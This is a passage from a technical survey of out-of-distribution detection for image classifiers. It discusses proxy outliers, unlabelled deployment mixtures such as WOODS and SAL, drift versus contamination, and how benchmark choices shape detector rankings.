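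SynOOD fine-tunes NegLabel with about 50,000 edited photographs. This lowers the average FPR@95 by 11 points, almost entirely because of improvements on Places and Textures. Results on SUN, which also consists of scenes, hardly changed, so redrawing photographs as background doesn't seem to teach the detector about scenery in general. Editing photographs worked clearly better than generating pictures directly from the negative labels, which lowered the average only to 21.9%.

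Outliers close to the known classes remain difficult to detect. On the near-OOD sets of the *OpenOOD* benchmark, MCM had an AUROC of 59.9, NegLabel 75.5 and SynOOD 77.6, with FPR@95 values of 81.0%, 74.7% and 71.7% respectively. Li, Jiang and colleagues list four methods that train on the full ImageNet dataset, with near-OOD AUROCs from 79.0 to 82.2. SynOOD is designed to generate outliers near the boundary, but its largest gains were on sets that are not near-OOD.

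#### Has the model already seen the outliers?

The image–text models behind detectors such as MCM and NegLabel learn from captioned web images, which almost certainly include plants, beaches and woven fabrics. Before the developer lists the known classes, the model has already learned what many of the absent classes look like and what people call them. Papers often present these detectors as working without OOD data, which is accurate in the narrow sense that the developer gives them no images of outliers.

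The pretraining data do not contain the domain variable, because whether a picture is OOD depends on a list of classes that did not exist when the captions were written. The developer supplies this variable later by choosing which class names count as known. Pretraining contributes features and words that separate known classes from absent ones.

Li and colleagues found that detection improved sharply in networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of their outliers, which suggests that this contribution is large. They did not run a comparable test for CLIP, which would require removing all images of a class from the web data and training again.

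Image–text detectors also change the meaning of "in-distribution", because they estimate whether the subject of a picture is on the developer's list of classes. If orchids are not listed, a web photograph of an orchid should be flagged even though it comes from CLIP's training distribution. That may be what the user wants, and it has the advantage that a drawing of a listed animal can still match its name. But it is a different task from detecting a change in the source of the data, and success at it does not show that ID data were enough.

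These results are therefore more fairly described as using "no OOD images after pretraining". This qualification matters most for products whose outliers are rare on the web. A new kind of defect in a semiconductor wafer may have no common name and few captioned photographs, so good results on orchids are weak evidence of whether CLIP would detect it.

### Transfer to unseen outliers

Defenders of proxy training reply that the proxies need not resemble the outliers a system will encounter. Hendrycks and colleagues found large improvements on datasets that were not among their proxies, so the network must have learned something more general than how to recognize its proxies.

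This reply holds mathematically in one case, when p_in and p_out never overlap and q is positive everywhere. Then g is zero on every outlier and positive on every ID input, so an ideal classifier would detect any outliers perfectly, whatever proxies it trained on. Uniform noise meets the condition on q but is a poor proxy in practice, because house numbers and photographs differ from noise in much the same way. With finite data, transfer depends on whether the cue that separates ID data from proxies also separates ID data from the outliers.

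Lee and colleagues provide a clear example of both outcomes. Before introducing their GAN, they trained classifiers with a real dataset as proxies. These are the detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate, first with ordinary training and then with proxies:

| Test outliers | ID: house numbers; proxies: CIFAR-10 | ID: CIFAR-10; proxies: house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The proxies' own dataset | 47.4 → 99.9 | 13.7 → 99.8 |
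| TinyImageNet | 49.0 → 100.0 | 13.6 → 9.9 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 46.3 → 100.0 | 14.0 → 10.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 56.1 → 100.0 | 2.8 → 3.3 |

The house-number classifier, trained with photographs as outliers, learned to reject other photographs and noise. When house numbers were the outliers, the photograph classifier learned to reject them but little else, and it became worse at detecting unfamiliar photographs. A developer who tested only on the dataset that supplied the outliers would have seen near-perfect detection in both cases.

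Large outlier collections are more likely to help, but they may contain images similar to the supposedly unseen test outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset, but did not remove every other picture of the same subjects. In experiments by Bitterwolf and colleagues, using OpenImages as proxy outliers reduced the share of celebrity faces that a CIFAR-10 detector accepted from 76.0% to 0.5%, but OpenImages probably contains many faces.

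Better evidence comes from outliers that no photograph collection would contain. Hendrycks and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 classifier on images whose pixel values were each chosen at random from two extremes. Training with proxy outliers raised its AUROC on these images from 79.9 to 99.8, although the proxies were all natural images. Their house-number classifier also improved on emojis, from 96.4 to 99.8, but had little room to improve.

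Training on proxies does help detectors reject other outliers, including some very unlike the proxies, so a developer with a large and varied collection usually has good reason to use it. The failures are most serious for outliers close to the ID data. CIFAR-100 detectors accepted most CIFAR-10 images, and accepted even more after training on proxies. An unfamiliar disease on a scan from the usual machine is also close to the ID data. Proxies from other machines could train the detector to recognize the machine, making it more likely to accept the scan.

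Developers can check for this by training on some groups of proxies and testing on others that differ in subject but come from the same source as the ID data. This test would have exposed the problem with CIFAR-10. However, it covers only outliers that somebody thought to collect. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone can assemble a representative set for a task like autonomous driving, where the outliers are different each time.

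## Unlabelled deployment data: recovering the domain posterior from a mixture

A system in use collects examples of the outliers it actually meets, although they arrive unlabelled and mixed with ordinary inputs. Let p_test be the density of these deployment inputs, which is the denominator of Bayes' formula for the domain posterior:

p_test(x) = (1 − π) p_in(x) + π p_out(x).

The domain posterior is therefore

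p(d_in | x) = (1 − π) p_in(x) / p_test(x).

Because the unknown p_out no longer appears on its own, a developer can estimate p_in from training inputs and p_test from deployment inputs, or train a classifier to tell the two samples apart without estimating either density. By the same formula as for proxy outliers, the classifier's ideal output s satisfies s/(1 − s) = p_in/p_test when the two samples are equal in size. The domain posterior is this ratio multiplied by 1 − π, which is the same for every input, so the two rank inputs in the same order whatever the outlier share π.

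Worlds A and B of the three-input example have identical training data but different deployment data. In world A, where most outliers are c, the inputs a, b and c make up 25%, 25% and 50% of deployment. In world B they make up 70%, 25% and 5%. The ratios p_in/p_test for a, b and c are 2, 1.6 and 0.2 in world A and 0.71, 1.6 and 2 in world B, so they rank the inputs correctly in both. This assumes that the ID inputs in deployment still follow p_in.

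The same problem arises in learning from positive and unlabelled data. A hospital database, for example, may record which patients have been diagnosed with a disease but not which of the others are free of it. In OOD detection, the training inputs are the positives and the deployment inputs are unlabelled. Elkan and Noto showed in 2008 that if the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives, a classifier trained to predict which examples are labelled outputs a constant times the probability of being positive. Again, the unknown constant affects the scale but not the ranking.

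### Estimating the outlier share

A system that should act only when an input is at least 80% likely to be ID also needs the factor 1 − π. Since π p_out(x) is never negative, p_test(x) is at least (1 − π) p_in(x) for every x, and so

1 − π ≤ the smallest value of p_test(x) / p_in(x).

In world A these ratios are 0.5, 0.625 and 5. The smallest equals the true 1 − π, and using it gives the correct posteriors of 1, 0.8 and 0.1. The bound is exact because outliers in world A never take the value a.

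Now suppose that π is still 0.5 but p_out gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6:

| Input | p_in | p_test | p_test / p_in | Estimated posterior | True posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.714 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.933 | 0.667 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.35 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.143 |

The smallest ratio is 0.7, which suggests an outlier share of 0.3. The estimate is wrong because 40% of this p_out is a copy of p_in. The other 60% gives a, b and c probabilities of 0, 0.067 and 0.933. A deployment with 50% outliers of the original kind produces exactly the same data distribution as one with 30% outliers of this purer kind, so no sample size can distinguish them. The estimated posterior still ranks the inputs correctly, but a system that requires a posterior of 0.8 would accept a and b even though both true posteriors are below 0.8. With exact densities, any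 error is in this direction, because the smallest ratio can overestimate 1 − π but never underestimate it.

The bound is exact when p_out is irreducible with respect to p_in, meaning that p_out is not a mixture containing some share of p_in. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) analysed this requirement for semi-supervised novelty detection. In the three-input example, irreducibility means that at least one input that occurs under p_in never occurs under p_out. For continuous inputs, it is enough that p_out/p_in gets arbitrarily close to zero somewhere.

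Irreducibility is an assumption about p_out that we cannot confirm from either sample, but it is much weaker than an assumption about where outliers lie. A frozen camera that keeps sending one street scene satisfies it, because its outliers never resemble the other scenes. Scans from a second hospital might violate it, if every kind of scan from the first hospital also turns up at the second. Even then, only one number remains unknown, whereas ID data alone leaves almost the whole posterior function undetermined.

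Statisticians call the task of finding 1 − π mixture proportion estimation, and finite samples make it harder than applying the formula. Suppose one kind of input makes up 1% of ID data and never occurs among the outliers, and π is 0.5. A sample of 1,000 deployment inputs contains five of them on average, but about 12% of samples contain two or fewer, which makes the estimated ratio at most 0.2 instead of 0.5. The minimum ratio over hundreds of such kinds will almost certainly come from a fluctuation like this, so estimators have to allow for sampling error. In 2015, Scott proved a convergence rate for one estimator under a condition somewhat stronger than irreducibility.

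### Training on the whole mixture

A developer can train a detector without estimating π at all. If a detector has false-alarm rate F and detection rate D, the share of deployment inputs that it rejects is

(1 − π) F + π D.

With F held fixed, the detector that rejects the most deployment inputs is also the one with the highest detection rate.

Suppose that F must not exceed 0.1 in the three-input example. The detector could reject every c, a random fifth of the a inputs, or a random quarter of the b inputs. In world A, these rules reject 50%, 5% and 6.25% of deployment inputs, so the correct choice is to reject every c. In world B, they reject 5%, 14% and 6.25%, so the correct choice is to reject a fifth of the a inputs.

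*Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) builds this principle into a method called WOODS. It fine-tunes a trained classifier to accept as few deployment inputs as possible, subject to limits on the false-alarm rate and the classification error. Counts of accepted inputs change in jumps, which gradient descent cannot handle, so WOODS replaces them with the smooth function σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), where t is the negative energy of the input times a learned slope. Because σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1, the smooth versions of the rates obey the same mixture formula as the exact ones. The experiments capped false alarms at 5% and the classification loss at twice that of the original classifier. WOODS enforces both limits with penalties that grow whenever the network still breaks them after a pass over the data.

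For a classifier with two classes, Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove that the smoothed acceptance rate on outliers exceeds the best achievable one by at most a constant times (ε_n + ε_m)/π. The terms ε_n and ε_m shrink as the numbers of labelled ID inputs and deployment inputs grow, if the class of networks is not too flexible. Large networks may not meet this condition, because they can memorize random labels. The researchers argue that weight decay and a low learning rate limit this flexibility, and conjecture that having to classify well also helps.

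The experiments simulated deployment by training on half of the CIFAR-100 training images and mixing the other half with outliers, at π = 0.1. The outliers in each mixture came from the dataset later used for testing. The table gives FPR@95, averaged over five OOD sets. Its last row is SAL, a later method that filters the mixture before training on it.

| Method | House numbers (SVHN) | Scenes (Places365) | Textures | Average |
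|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, ID data only | 84.6 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 79.9 |
| Generalized ODIN, ID data only | 83.4 | 80.6 | 83.8 | 76.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance, ID data only | 57.5 | 88.8 | 39.4 | 59.6 |
| Outlier exposure on the mixture | 1.6 | 60.2 | 27.9 | 18.9 |
| WOODS | 0.5 | 37.9 | 17.9 | 11.5 |
| WOODS with a separate detection network | 0.1 | 29.6 | 9.1 | 7.8 |
| SAL | 0.1 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 1.9 |

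Every method that used the mixture did far better on average than those that did not, even though 90% of the mixture was ID. Outlier exposure, one of these methods, treated the whole mixture as outliers. Katz-Samuels and colleagues attribute its weaker results to its assumption that proxy outliers do not overlap with ID data. But with unlimited data, this overlap need not make the ranking worse. If the mixture replaces the proxies, the domain part of the ideal solution is p_in/(p_in + λ p_test), which still rises with p_in/p_test. The weaker results must therefore come from finite data and training, or from the class certainty that outlier exposure includes in its score.

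The results also rely on information that an ordinary deployment would not provide. Katz-Samuels and colleagues validated on known outlier images from the same distribution as the outliers in the mixture. A developer with only unlabelled inputs would have to choose the settings another way, for instance by comparing how many held-out deployment inputs each version rejects at the same false-alarm rate.

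### Filtering the mixture first

Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, look for probable outliers in the mixture before training a detector. Their method, SAL (Separate And Learn), has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled ID data and average the gradient of its loss over those data.
2. For each deployment input, compute the gradient the loss would have if the classifier's own prediction were correct, and subtract the ID average.
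3. Find the single direction along which these differences are largest overall, and score each input by the squared length of its difference in that direction.
4. Keep the inputs whose scores exceed a threshold as candidate outliers. The threshold can be one that 95% of ID inputs fall below.
5. Train a detector to separate the labelled ID inputs from the candidates, while continuing to train the classifier.

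The filter relies on outliers producing unusual gradients. A gradient computed from the classifier's own prediction has as a factor the difference between its class probabilities and complete certainty. This difference is 0.4 in each class for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, but only 0.01 for 0.99 and 0.01. An outlier that the classifier labels very confidently therefore has a gradient close to zero and tends to pass the filter. The filter would have difficulty catching the dogs that a car-and-truck classifier confidently labelled as trucks, however many the mixture contained.

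When the outliers were textures and the ID data were CIFAR-10, the filter missed 17% of the outliers and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the ID images. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, it missed 30% and wrongly flagged 3.7%. At π = 0.1, the CIFAR-100 error rates mean that about 68% of the flagged candidates would be outliers, compared with 10% of the original mixture.

The candidates include no inputs from below the threshold, so an ideal classifier with unlimited data would accept all the outliers that the filter missed. Yet the final CIFAR-100 detector accepted only 5.7% of textures, so the network must have generalized from the outliers it was given to similar ones that the filter missed. Filtering seems to help because data are limited and most of the mixture is ID. With unlimited data, training on the whole mixture would be better. The choice of filter also matters, since the average FPR@95 rose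 from 1.9% to 23.8% when Du and colleagues used a different gradient score, GradNorm.

Du and colleagues prove that the filter misses few outliers when there is enough data, the classifier can fit the ID data well, and the mean gradient of the mixture is far enough from that of the ID data. This distance must be at least about √π (0.32 at π = 0.1) plus an amount that depends on the ID loss for the main error term to vanish. They report that the conditions hold easily in practice.

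However, the published proof appears to need a further condition. One step divides the filter scores by their upper limit but leaves their average undivided, which is valid only if that limit is at most 1. Under that condition, gradients have a length of at most 0.71, so outliers making up a share π of the mixture can move its mean gradient by at most 1.41π, or 0.14 at π = 0.1. On this reading, the theorem cannot guarantee that the filter misses fewer than 80% of outliers at that share. The filter did much better in the experiments, so the theorem does not explain its success.

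#### Medians instead of a direction

Abbas, Falahati and colleagues (2025), in *Medix*, keep SAL's last step but filter with medians. They take the median of each gradient component over the mixture and measure how far the result is from the average ID gradient. As they added house numbers to a set of CIFAR-10 images, this distance grew steadily. Their algorithm therefore removes the inputs whose individual removal would reduce the distance most, recomputes the median, and repeats until the distance hardly changes. The removed inputs become the candidate outliers.

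Their theorems concern an ideal filter that knows how many ID inputs the mixture contains and keeps the best subset of that size. With a large sample, the filter discards at most a share π/(1 − π) of the ID inputs. The share of outliers it keeps is at most (1 − π)/(2π), plus a term that shrinks as the gradients of outliers and ID inputs grow further apart. At π = 0.1 these limits are 11% and 450%, and the second is uninformative because a share cannot exceed 100%. Both limits are below 100% only when π is between one third and one half.

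The first limit would hold even for a filter that chose at random, because a filter that discards exactly as many inputs as there are outliers can discard at most that many ID inputs. Abbas and colleagues also say that the theorems do not cover the step-by-step algorithm they run, which they support with experiments.

In those experiments, outliers made up half of the mixture. The average FPR@95 was 5.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 6.7% for WOODS, and 0.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.4%. The main comparison leaves out SAL. The filter's settings were chosen to maximize OOD performance, which again requires known outliers.

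### Rare outliers and outliers that change

These experiments all build their "wild" data by mixing two datasets. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests detectors on plant photographs, describes WOODS as making the most realistic assumption of the methods it compares. But the paper also creates its mixture, by adding images from ImageNet-O, a public set of outliers, to unlabelled plant images. A real deployment may have many kinds of outliers, each rare, and the kinds may change.

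Katz-Samuels and colleagues tested both difficulties with a mixture of CIFAR-100 and a varied collection of 300,000 web images. The table shows FPR@95 on images from the same collection and on house numbers, which were not in the mixture:

| Outlier share π in the mixture | Outlier exposure, same collection | WOODS, same collection | WOODS, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 75.3 | 62.5 | 74.5 |
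| 0.1 | 72.2 | 55.5 | 71.7 |
| 0.2 | 65.4 | 49.9 | 71.6 |
| 0.5 | 53.7 | 45.0 | 69.4 |
| 1 | 44.3 | 45.6 | 62.1 |

At π = 0.1, WOODS accepted 0.5% of house numbers when the mixture contained house numbers. When the mixture contained the web images instead, it accepted 71.7% of house numbers and even 55.5% of new images from the same web collection. This collection is harder partly because it is varied and partly because it comes from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-100. The near-perfect results in the earlier table therefore depend on the mixture having one distinctive kind of outlier that does not change after training.

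WOODS still did better on house numbers than the energy score of the original classifier, which accepted 85.8% of them. Katz-Samuels and colleagues credit the energy score built into the method, which is somewhat informative even before any outliers arrive. The version with a separate detection network does better when the outliers stay the same, but they expect it to cope less well with new ones, because without outlier training that network would be no better than guessing.

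The rarer outliers are, the longer the developer must also wait to collect enough data. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 5% that catches 90% of outliers rejects 13.5% of deployment inputs at π = 0.1, 5.85% at π = 0.01 and 5.085% at π = 0.001. A useless detector with the same false-alarm rate rejects 5% in each case. For the difference to reach three standard errors, the developer needs roughly 60 inputs at π = 0.1, 5,900 at π = 0.01 and 590,000 at π = 0.001, even if the false-alarm rate is known exactly. Choosing among many possible detectors takes even more data.

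During this time the system has to rely on a detector built from ID data or proxy outliers. A few early mistakes may be acceptable in a service that sorts photographs if detection improves later, but in a driverless car the first outlier may cause an accident.

### When the in-distribution data move

The mixture formula attributes every difference between training and deployment data to outliers. Suppose the deployment in the three-input example contains no outliers, but the ID probabilities have drifted from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The smallest value of p_test/p_in is now 0.8, so the method estimates an outlier share of 20% and gives c a 0.32 posterior probability of being ID. The data would be identical if p_in had stayed the same and 20% of inputs were outliers with probabilities of 0, 0.15 and 0.85.

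This answer may be enough for a developer who wants to detect any departure from the training data. But if a product trained on summer images should keep working in winter, the detector will reject good inputs.

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the 2026 preprint that compares drift with lookalike outliers, puts a number on this ambiguity. In its notation higher scores mean "more likely OOD". Let P be the distribution of ID scores at training time, α the highest false-alarm rate the user allows, and Q the distribution of the most suspicious α of ID scores. The two worlds are:

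- **Drift.** There are no outliers, but ID scores now follow (1 − π)P + πQ.
- **Contamination.** ID scores still follow P, and a share π of deployment inputs are outliers whose scores follow Q.

Both produce the same unlabelled scores. If a procedure that sets its threshold without labels keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α in the drift world, its detection rate in the contamination world cannot exceed

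κ = α / (π + α(1 − π)).

To see why, let D be the share of Q above the threshold. The procedure must put the threshold inside the suspicious tail, because a lower one would cause too many false alarms in the drift world. The tail contains a share α of P, so a share αD of P lies above the threshold. The share of all deployment inputs above it is (1 − π)αD + πD. These are all false alarms in the drift world, so their share must not exceed α, which gives D ≤ κ. With α = 0.1 and π = 0.05, κ is 0.1/0.145, or 0.69. A developer with labels could detect every outlier in the contamination world at the same false-alarm rate.

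The ceiling on detection assumes outliers that look exactly like the ID tail, and detection can be better when they look less like ID data. The ceiling also applies only to procedures guaranteed to control false alarms under this kind of drift. A developer who knows that the ID distribution has not shifted can ignore it.

The paper proposes a cautious threshold rule called CDC. It estimates an upper limit u on the outlier share and flags the fraction α(1 − u) of deployment inputs that look most suspicious. If α is 0.1 and u is 0.2, it flags 8% of inputs. At least 80% are ID, so the false-alarm rate is at most 10% even if every flagged input is ID.

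CDC estimates the outlier share from conformal p-values. Half of ID inputs should have a p-value above 0.5, so if only 45% of deployment inputs do, the estimate is 10%. CDC then adds a margin for sampling error. This method applies the earlier bound on 1 − π to a single region. Outliers with p-values above 0.5 make the estimate too low, while drift towards more unusual ID inputs makes it too high, which is the safe direction. A developer who is unsure how these errors balance can set u to the largest outlier share the product has to tolerate.

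In the paper's tests, a threshold set on training data for a 10% false-alarm rate produced an actual rate of 19.4%. Where drift was substantial and outliers made up at most 10% of inputs, CDC lowered the average false-alarm rate to 4.2%. Its median detection rate was 67% of what a threshold set on known in-distribution test data achieved.

#### Detectors that learn from their own guesses

Some detectors keep changing while in use, which is called test-time adaptation. One type stores the most suspicious inputs in a dictionary of presumed outliers and scores new inputs as more suspicious if they resemble the stored ones. When an ID input enters the dictionary by mistake, similar ID inputs score as more suspicious, so more of them enter. The paper calls this self-poisoning.

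Let ρ be the share of the dictionary that is actually ID. The paper models the probability that the next stored input is ID as a + bρ, where b measures how strongly past mistakes cause new ones. If b is below 1, ρ settles at a/(1 − b), capped at 1. With outliers at 1% of the stream, the measured values were a = 0.94 and b = 0.03, which imply a dictionary that is 97% ID. With outliers at 50%, they were a = 0.02 and b = 0.90, which imply 20%. The dictionary fills with more ID inputs when outliers are rare because these detectors store a fixed share of every batch, even when the batch contains no outliers.

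Updating this type of detector lowered its AUROC by an average of 0.163 in streams where outliers came in bursts and made up at most 10% of inputs. A repeat with new random seeds gave a loss of 0.114. The paper is a single-author preprint, but it covers 96 combinations of networks and datasets across images, text and documents.

Its remedy, WARDEN, compares each candidate for the dictionary with a fixed reserve of ID inputs, never with the dictionary. An early mistake therefore cannot make later ones more likely, and in the main tests no dictionary was more than 11.1% ID. But at the same nominal false-alarm limit, WARDEN's median detection rate was 11 percentage points lower than that of the unadapted score alone, because it set aside half of its false-alarm allowance for a dictionary that contributed almost nothing.

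## Benchmarks: how the choice of test outliers supplies the missing information

A benchmark for OOD detection pairs an ID dataset with other datasets that serve as outliers. The choice of outliers fixes p_out, so every detector has a definite AUROC and detection rate. A developer who picks the detector with the best result is using labelled OOD data, even if the detector was trained only on ID data.

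Suppose a developer in the three-input example has to choose between two scores, one that ranks inputs by p_in and one that ranks them in the opposite order. Against world A's outliers, their AUROCs are 0.925 and 0.075. Against world B's, they are 0.295 and 0.705. The training data are identical, so the benchmark alone decides which score the developer uses. This choice conveys only one bit of information about p_out, but it is the bit that the training data lacked. (Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's settings from 210 combinations, which can convey almost eight bits.)

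Measuring a detector becomes supervision only when somebody acts on the result by keeping one setting, layer or method and dropping the others. Much of this selection happens before a developer starts work, because researchers tend to publish methods that do well on the usual test sets.

### Where outliers enter the protocol

*OpenOOD v1.5*, the 2023 test bed by Zhang and colleagues, has a relatively careful protocol, but OOD data still enter it at several points:

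| Decision | OOD data involved | Rule in *OpenOOD v1.5* |
|---|---|---|
| Training the network | Proxy outliers, for methods that use them | Their classes must differ from those of the test outliers |
| Choosing settings and a stopping point | Labelled validation outliers | Keep the version that does best on validation data |
| Sorting test sets into near and far | Earlier results on each test set (ImageNet only) | Call the harder sets near-OOD |
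| Testing | Two near-OOD and three or four far-OOD sets | Average the AUROC within each group |
| Choosing a method | Published test results | A public leaderboard |

Zhang and colleagues also require the validation outliers to have different classes from the test outliers, but allow both to come from the same source. For CIFAR-10, the validation outliers are 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes, and the near-OOD test includes images from other Tiny ImageNet classes. For ImageNet, 1,763 images from OpenImage-O are used for validation and the rest for testing. A setting that relies on a quirk of either collection would therefore improve the test result too.

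The first version of *OpenOOD* was less strict because its training outliers shared classes with its test outliers. Zhang and colleagues say this overlap turned detection into a trivial supervised problem. The new version also excludes the resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet pictures from the ODIN experiments, because obvious artifacts make them easy to detect. Hsu and colleagues also tested on resized LSUN scenes, so some of their high AUROCs may be due to artifacts.

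### Testing on outliers that tuning never used

In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) measured how much reported accuracy depends on using the same outliers for tuning and testing. Their procedure, OD-test, takes ID data from one dataset, outliers for fitting the detector's threshold and other settings from a second, and test outliers from a third. ID and OOD inputs count equally, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. They tested each method on all 308 compatible combinations of their datasets.

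The simplest method was a binary classifier trained to separate the first dataset from the second. It was almost perfect on those two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the outliers came from a third. If it still accepted nearly all ID images, it detected only about 36% of the new outliers. In general, the methods that could fit the validation outliers most closely lost the most accuracy. ODIN did best on the larger images, but its average accuracy was below 80%.

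Part of such a drop can come from the threshold. Suppose ID inputs score between 8 and 10, validation outliers between 0 and 2, and test outliers between 5.5 and 6. A threshold of 5, halfway between the first two groups, accepts every test outlier, so accuracy is 50% even though the AUROC is 1. Setting the threshold on ID data would avoid this failure.

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, used no OOD data for tuning in their main experiment and compared methods on 16 pairs of small-image datasets. With all the training data, the Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN on 12 pairs and each of its other two competitors on at least 12, so the title overstates this result. But a paper that tested only on the other pairs could have reported the opposite ranking. With a tenth of the training data, the Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN on only three pairs, probably because its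 covariance matrix takes many examples to estimate.

They also constructed two cases in the plane to show why rankings reverse. In one, the outliers lie far from both classes and far from the boundary between them. The classifier is very confident there, so the maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 0, while the distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 100. In the other, the outliers lie close to the boundary and to a few stray ID points, and the softmax probability has an AUROC of 100 while the distance has 32.5. Both approaches classify ID test data perfectly in both cases, so classification accuracy doesn't help in choosing a detector.

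### Rankings on newer benchmarks

These studies used networks and detectors that are now old, but *OpenOOD v1.5* still found no single winner among about 40 methods. The table gives AUROCs for five of them:

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
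| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| Generalized ODIN | 89.1 | 95.5 | 70.8 | 85.5 |

ASH, which removes most of a late layer's activations and simplifies the rest, is the best of the five on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. The mix of outliers matters even with one ID dataset. On ImageNet, KNN is 4.9 points behind the maximum softmax probability on near-OOD sets and 5.0 points ahead on far-OOD sets. The AUROC on a mixture of outliers is the weighted average of the AUROCs on its parts, so the better choice between the two depends on whether more than half of a product's outliers resemble the near-OOD sets, and the ID data do not contain that proportion.

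Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. They used near and far outliers, "extreme" ones such as handwritten digits, and synthetic images that imitate problems like sensor failure. SCALE, which reshapes a network's activations, had the best average rank, 5.15 out of 21, but no detector was best for every network. The choice of outlier group accounted for 34% of the variance in AUROC. The interaction between network and detector accounted for 21%, far more than either factor alone.

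SCALE, ASH and ReAct (which clips unusually large activations) had their best or nearly their best results on the standard ResNet-50. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that researchers developed these methods on that network and fitted them to its particular properties. We'd expect this if researchers have been using benchmark results to guide the design of detectors.

GRAM, a detector that looks for unusual correlations between features at several layers, illustrates how much the test outliers matter. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, it ranked fourth from the bottom among 19 methods applied to a trained ResNet-50, on both near-OOD and far-OOD sets. In the 2026 comparison, its average rank was 6.54, among the best. The extreme and synthetic outliers may explain much of the difference, although the implementations may also differ.

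Krumpl and colleagues tuned their adjustable detectors on a validation set that included OOD images, although they describe their detectors as needing no OOD samples. They could not have used ID accuracy instead, because across the 56 networks, average AUROC rose with accuracy up to the standard network's 76.2% and then declined slightly.

### Known classes in unfamiliar form

Krumpl and colleagues did not include covariate shift, and researchers disagree about how a benchmark should label it. *OpenOOD v1.5* has a "full-spectrum" test that counts covariate-shifted images of known classes as ID. These images come from ImageNet-C (blur, noise and other corruptions), ImageNet-R (other styles) and ImageNet-V2 (a new collection of photographs). Zhang and colleagues argue that a person would not call a dog in a blurry photo unknown, and that rejecting the image wastes the classifier's ability to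 recognize the dog.

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) counts covariate-shifted inputs as OOD because covariate shift can make a network's output unreliable. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R as OOD data. Rejecting a blurry photo of a dog is therefore a correct detection in an evaluation like this, but a false alarm in one that treats blurry images of the training classes as in-distribution.

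Whether shifted images count as ID or OOD can change which detector scores higher. On near-OOD images in the standard ImageNet test, the maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 76.0 and GradNorm, a gradient-based score, has 73.0. When the shifted images count as ID, the figures are 60.8 and 62.7, and the near-OOD AUROC of most methods falls by more than 10 points.

The formal definition in *OpenOOD v1.5* does not support the full-spectrum labels. It calls a distribution OOD if nearly all its probability lies where the ID distribution has almost none. A collection of heavily corrupted photographs would qualify if the training data contained almost nothing like them. The benchmark nevertheless counts such pictures as ID because their classes are known. (The definition also builds in the assumption that the supports of p_in and p_out do not overlap.)

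In principle, a detector could have a perfect AUROC whether shifted images of known classes are labeled in-distribution or out-of-distribution. It would have to rank ordinary images of known classes first, shifted images of known classes second and new classes last. The developer would then only have to move the threshold to switch between the two labels. Existing detectors often fail to produce this order. On DomainNet, for example, Generalized ODIN was more likely to reject crude drawings of known classes than photographs of new ones.

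ID data cannot determine the right threshold, because that depends on what the detector is for. A service that sorts holiday pictures should accept a blurry photo of a dog if the classifier still labels it correctly. A hospital that has approved a classifier for one type of scanner may want to reject scans from any other type, even if the classifier would label them correctly, because nobody has checked that it does.

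The most suitable detector again depends on the purpose, since some users only want to avoid wrong answers. In the full-spectrum test, the standard classifier's accuracy is 76.2% on ordinary images and 54.4% on all images counted as ID, so it must be below 54.4% on the shifted ones. These users would want to reject many shifted images and many ordinary ones, because the classifier gets them wrong. Krumpl and colleagues found that the maximum softmax probability separated correct from incorrect predictions on ID images with an AUROC of 84.8, while GRAM did no better than chance.

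No single method leads on near, far and covariate-shifted inputs in any of the published comparisons cited here. With ImageNet as ID data, the highest near-OOD AUROC in *OpenOOD v1.5* was 82.2, from ASH on a network trained with AugMix, which mixes altered copies of training images. The best result in the full-spectrum version was 69.7, from AugMix with SHE, a score based on stored class templates. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that a variant of ASH outperformed comparable methods in its full-spectrum tests. When covariate shift counts as OOD, *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) found that detectors without outlier supervision were close to chance on small shifts, and that most had AUROCs of only 74 to 76 on larger ones.

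### Test sets with the wrong labels

OOD test sets can also contain images that are ID by the sets' own definitions. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, examined 400 random images from each of the OOD sets commonly used with ImageNet. They counted an image as ID if it showed an object from any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, even in the background. Some OOD classes duplicate ImageNet classes, as "hayfield" duplicates "hay". Other images contain an ID object by accident, such as a zebra in the "striped" class of a texture collection.

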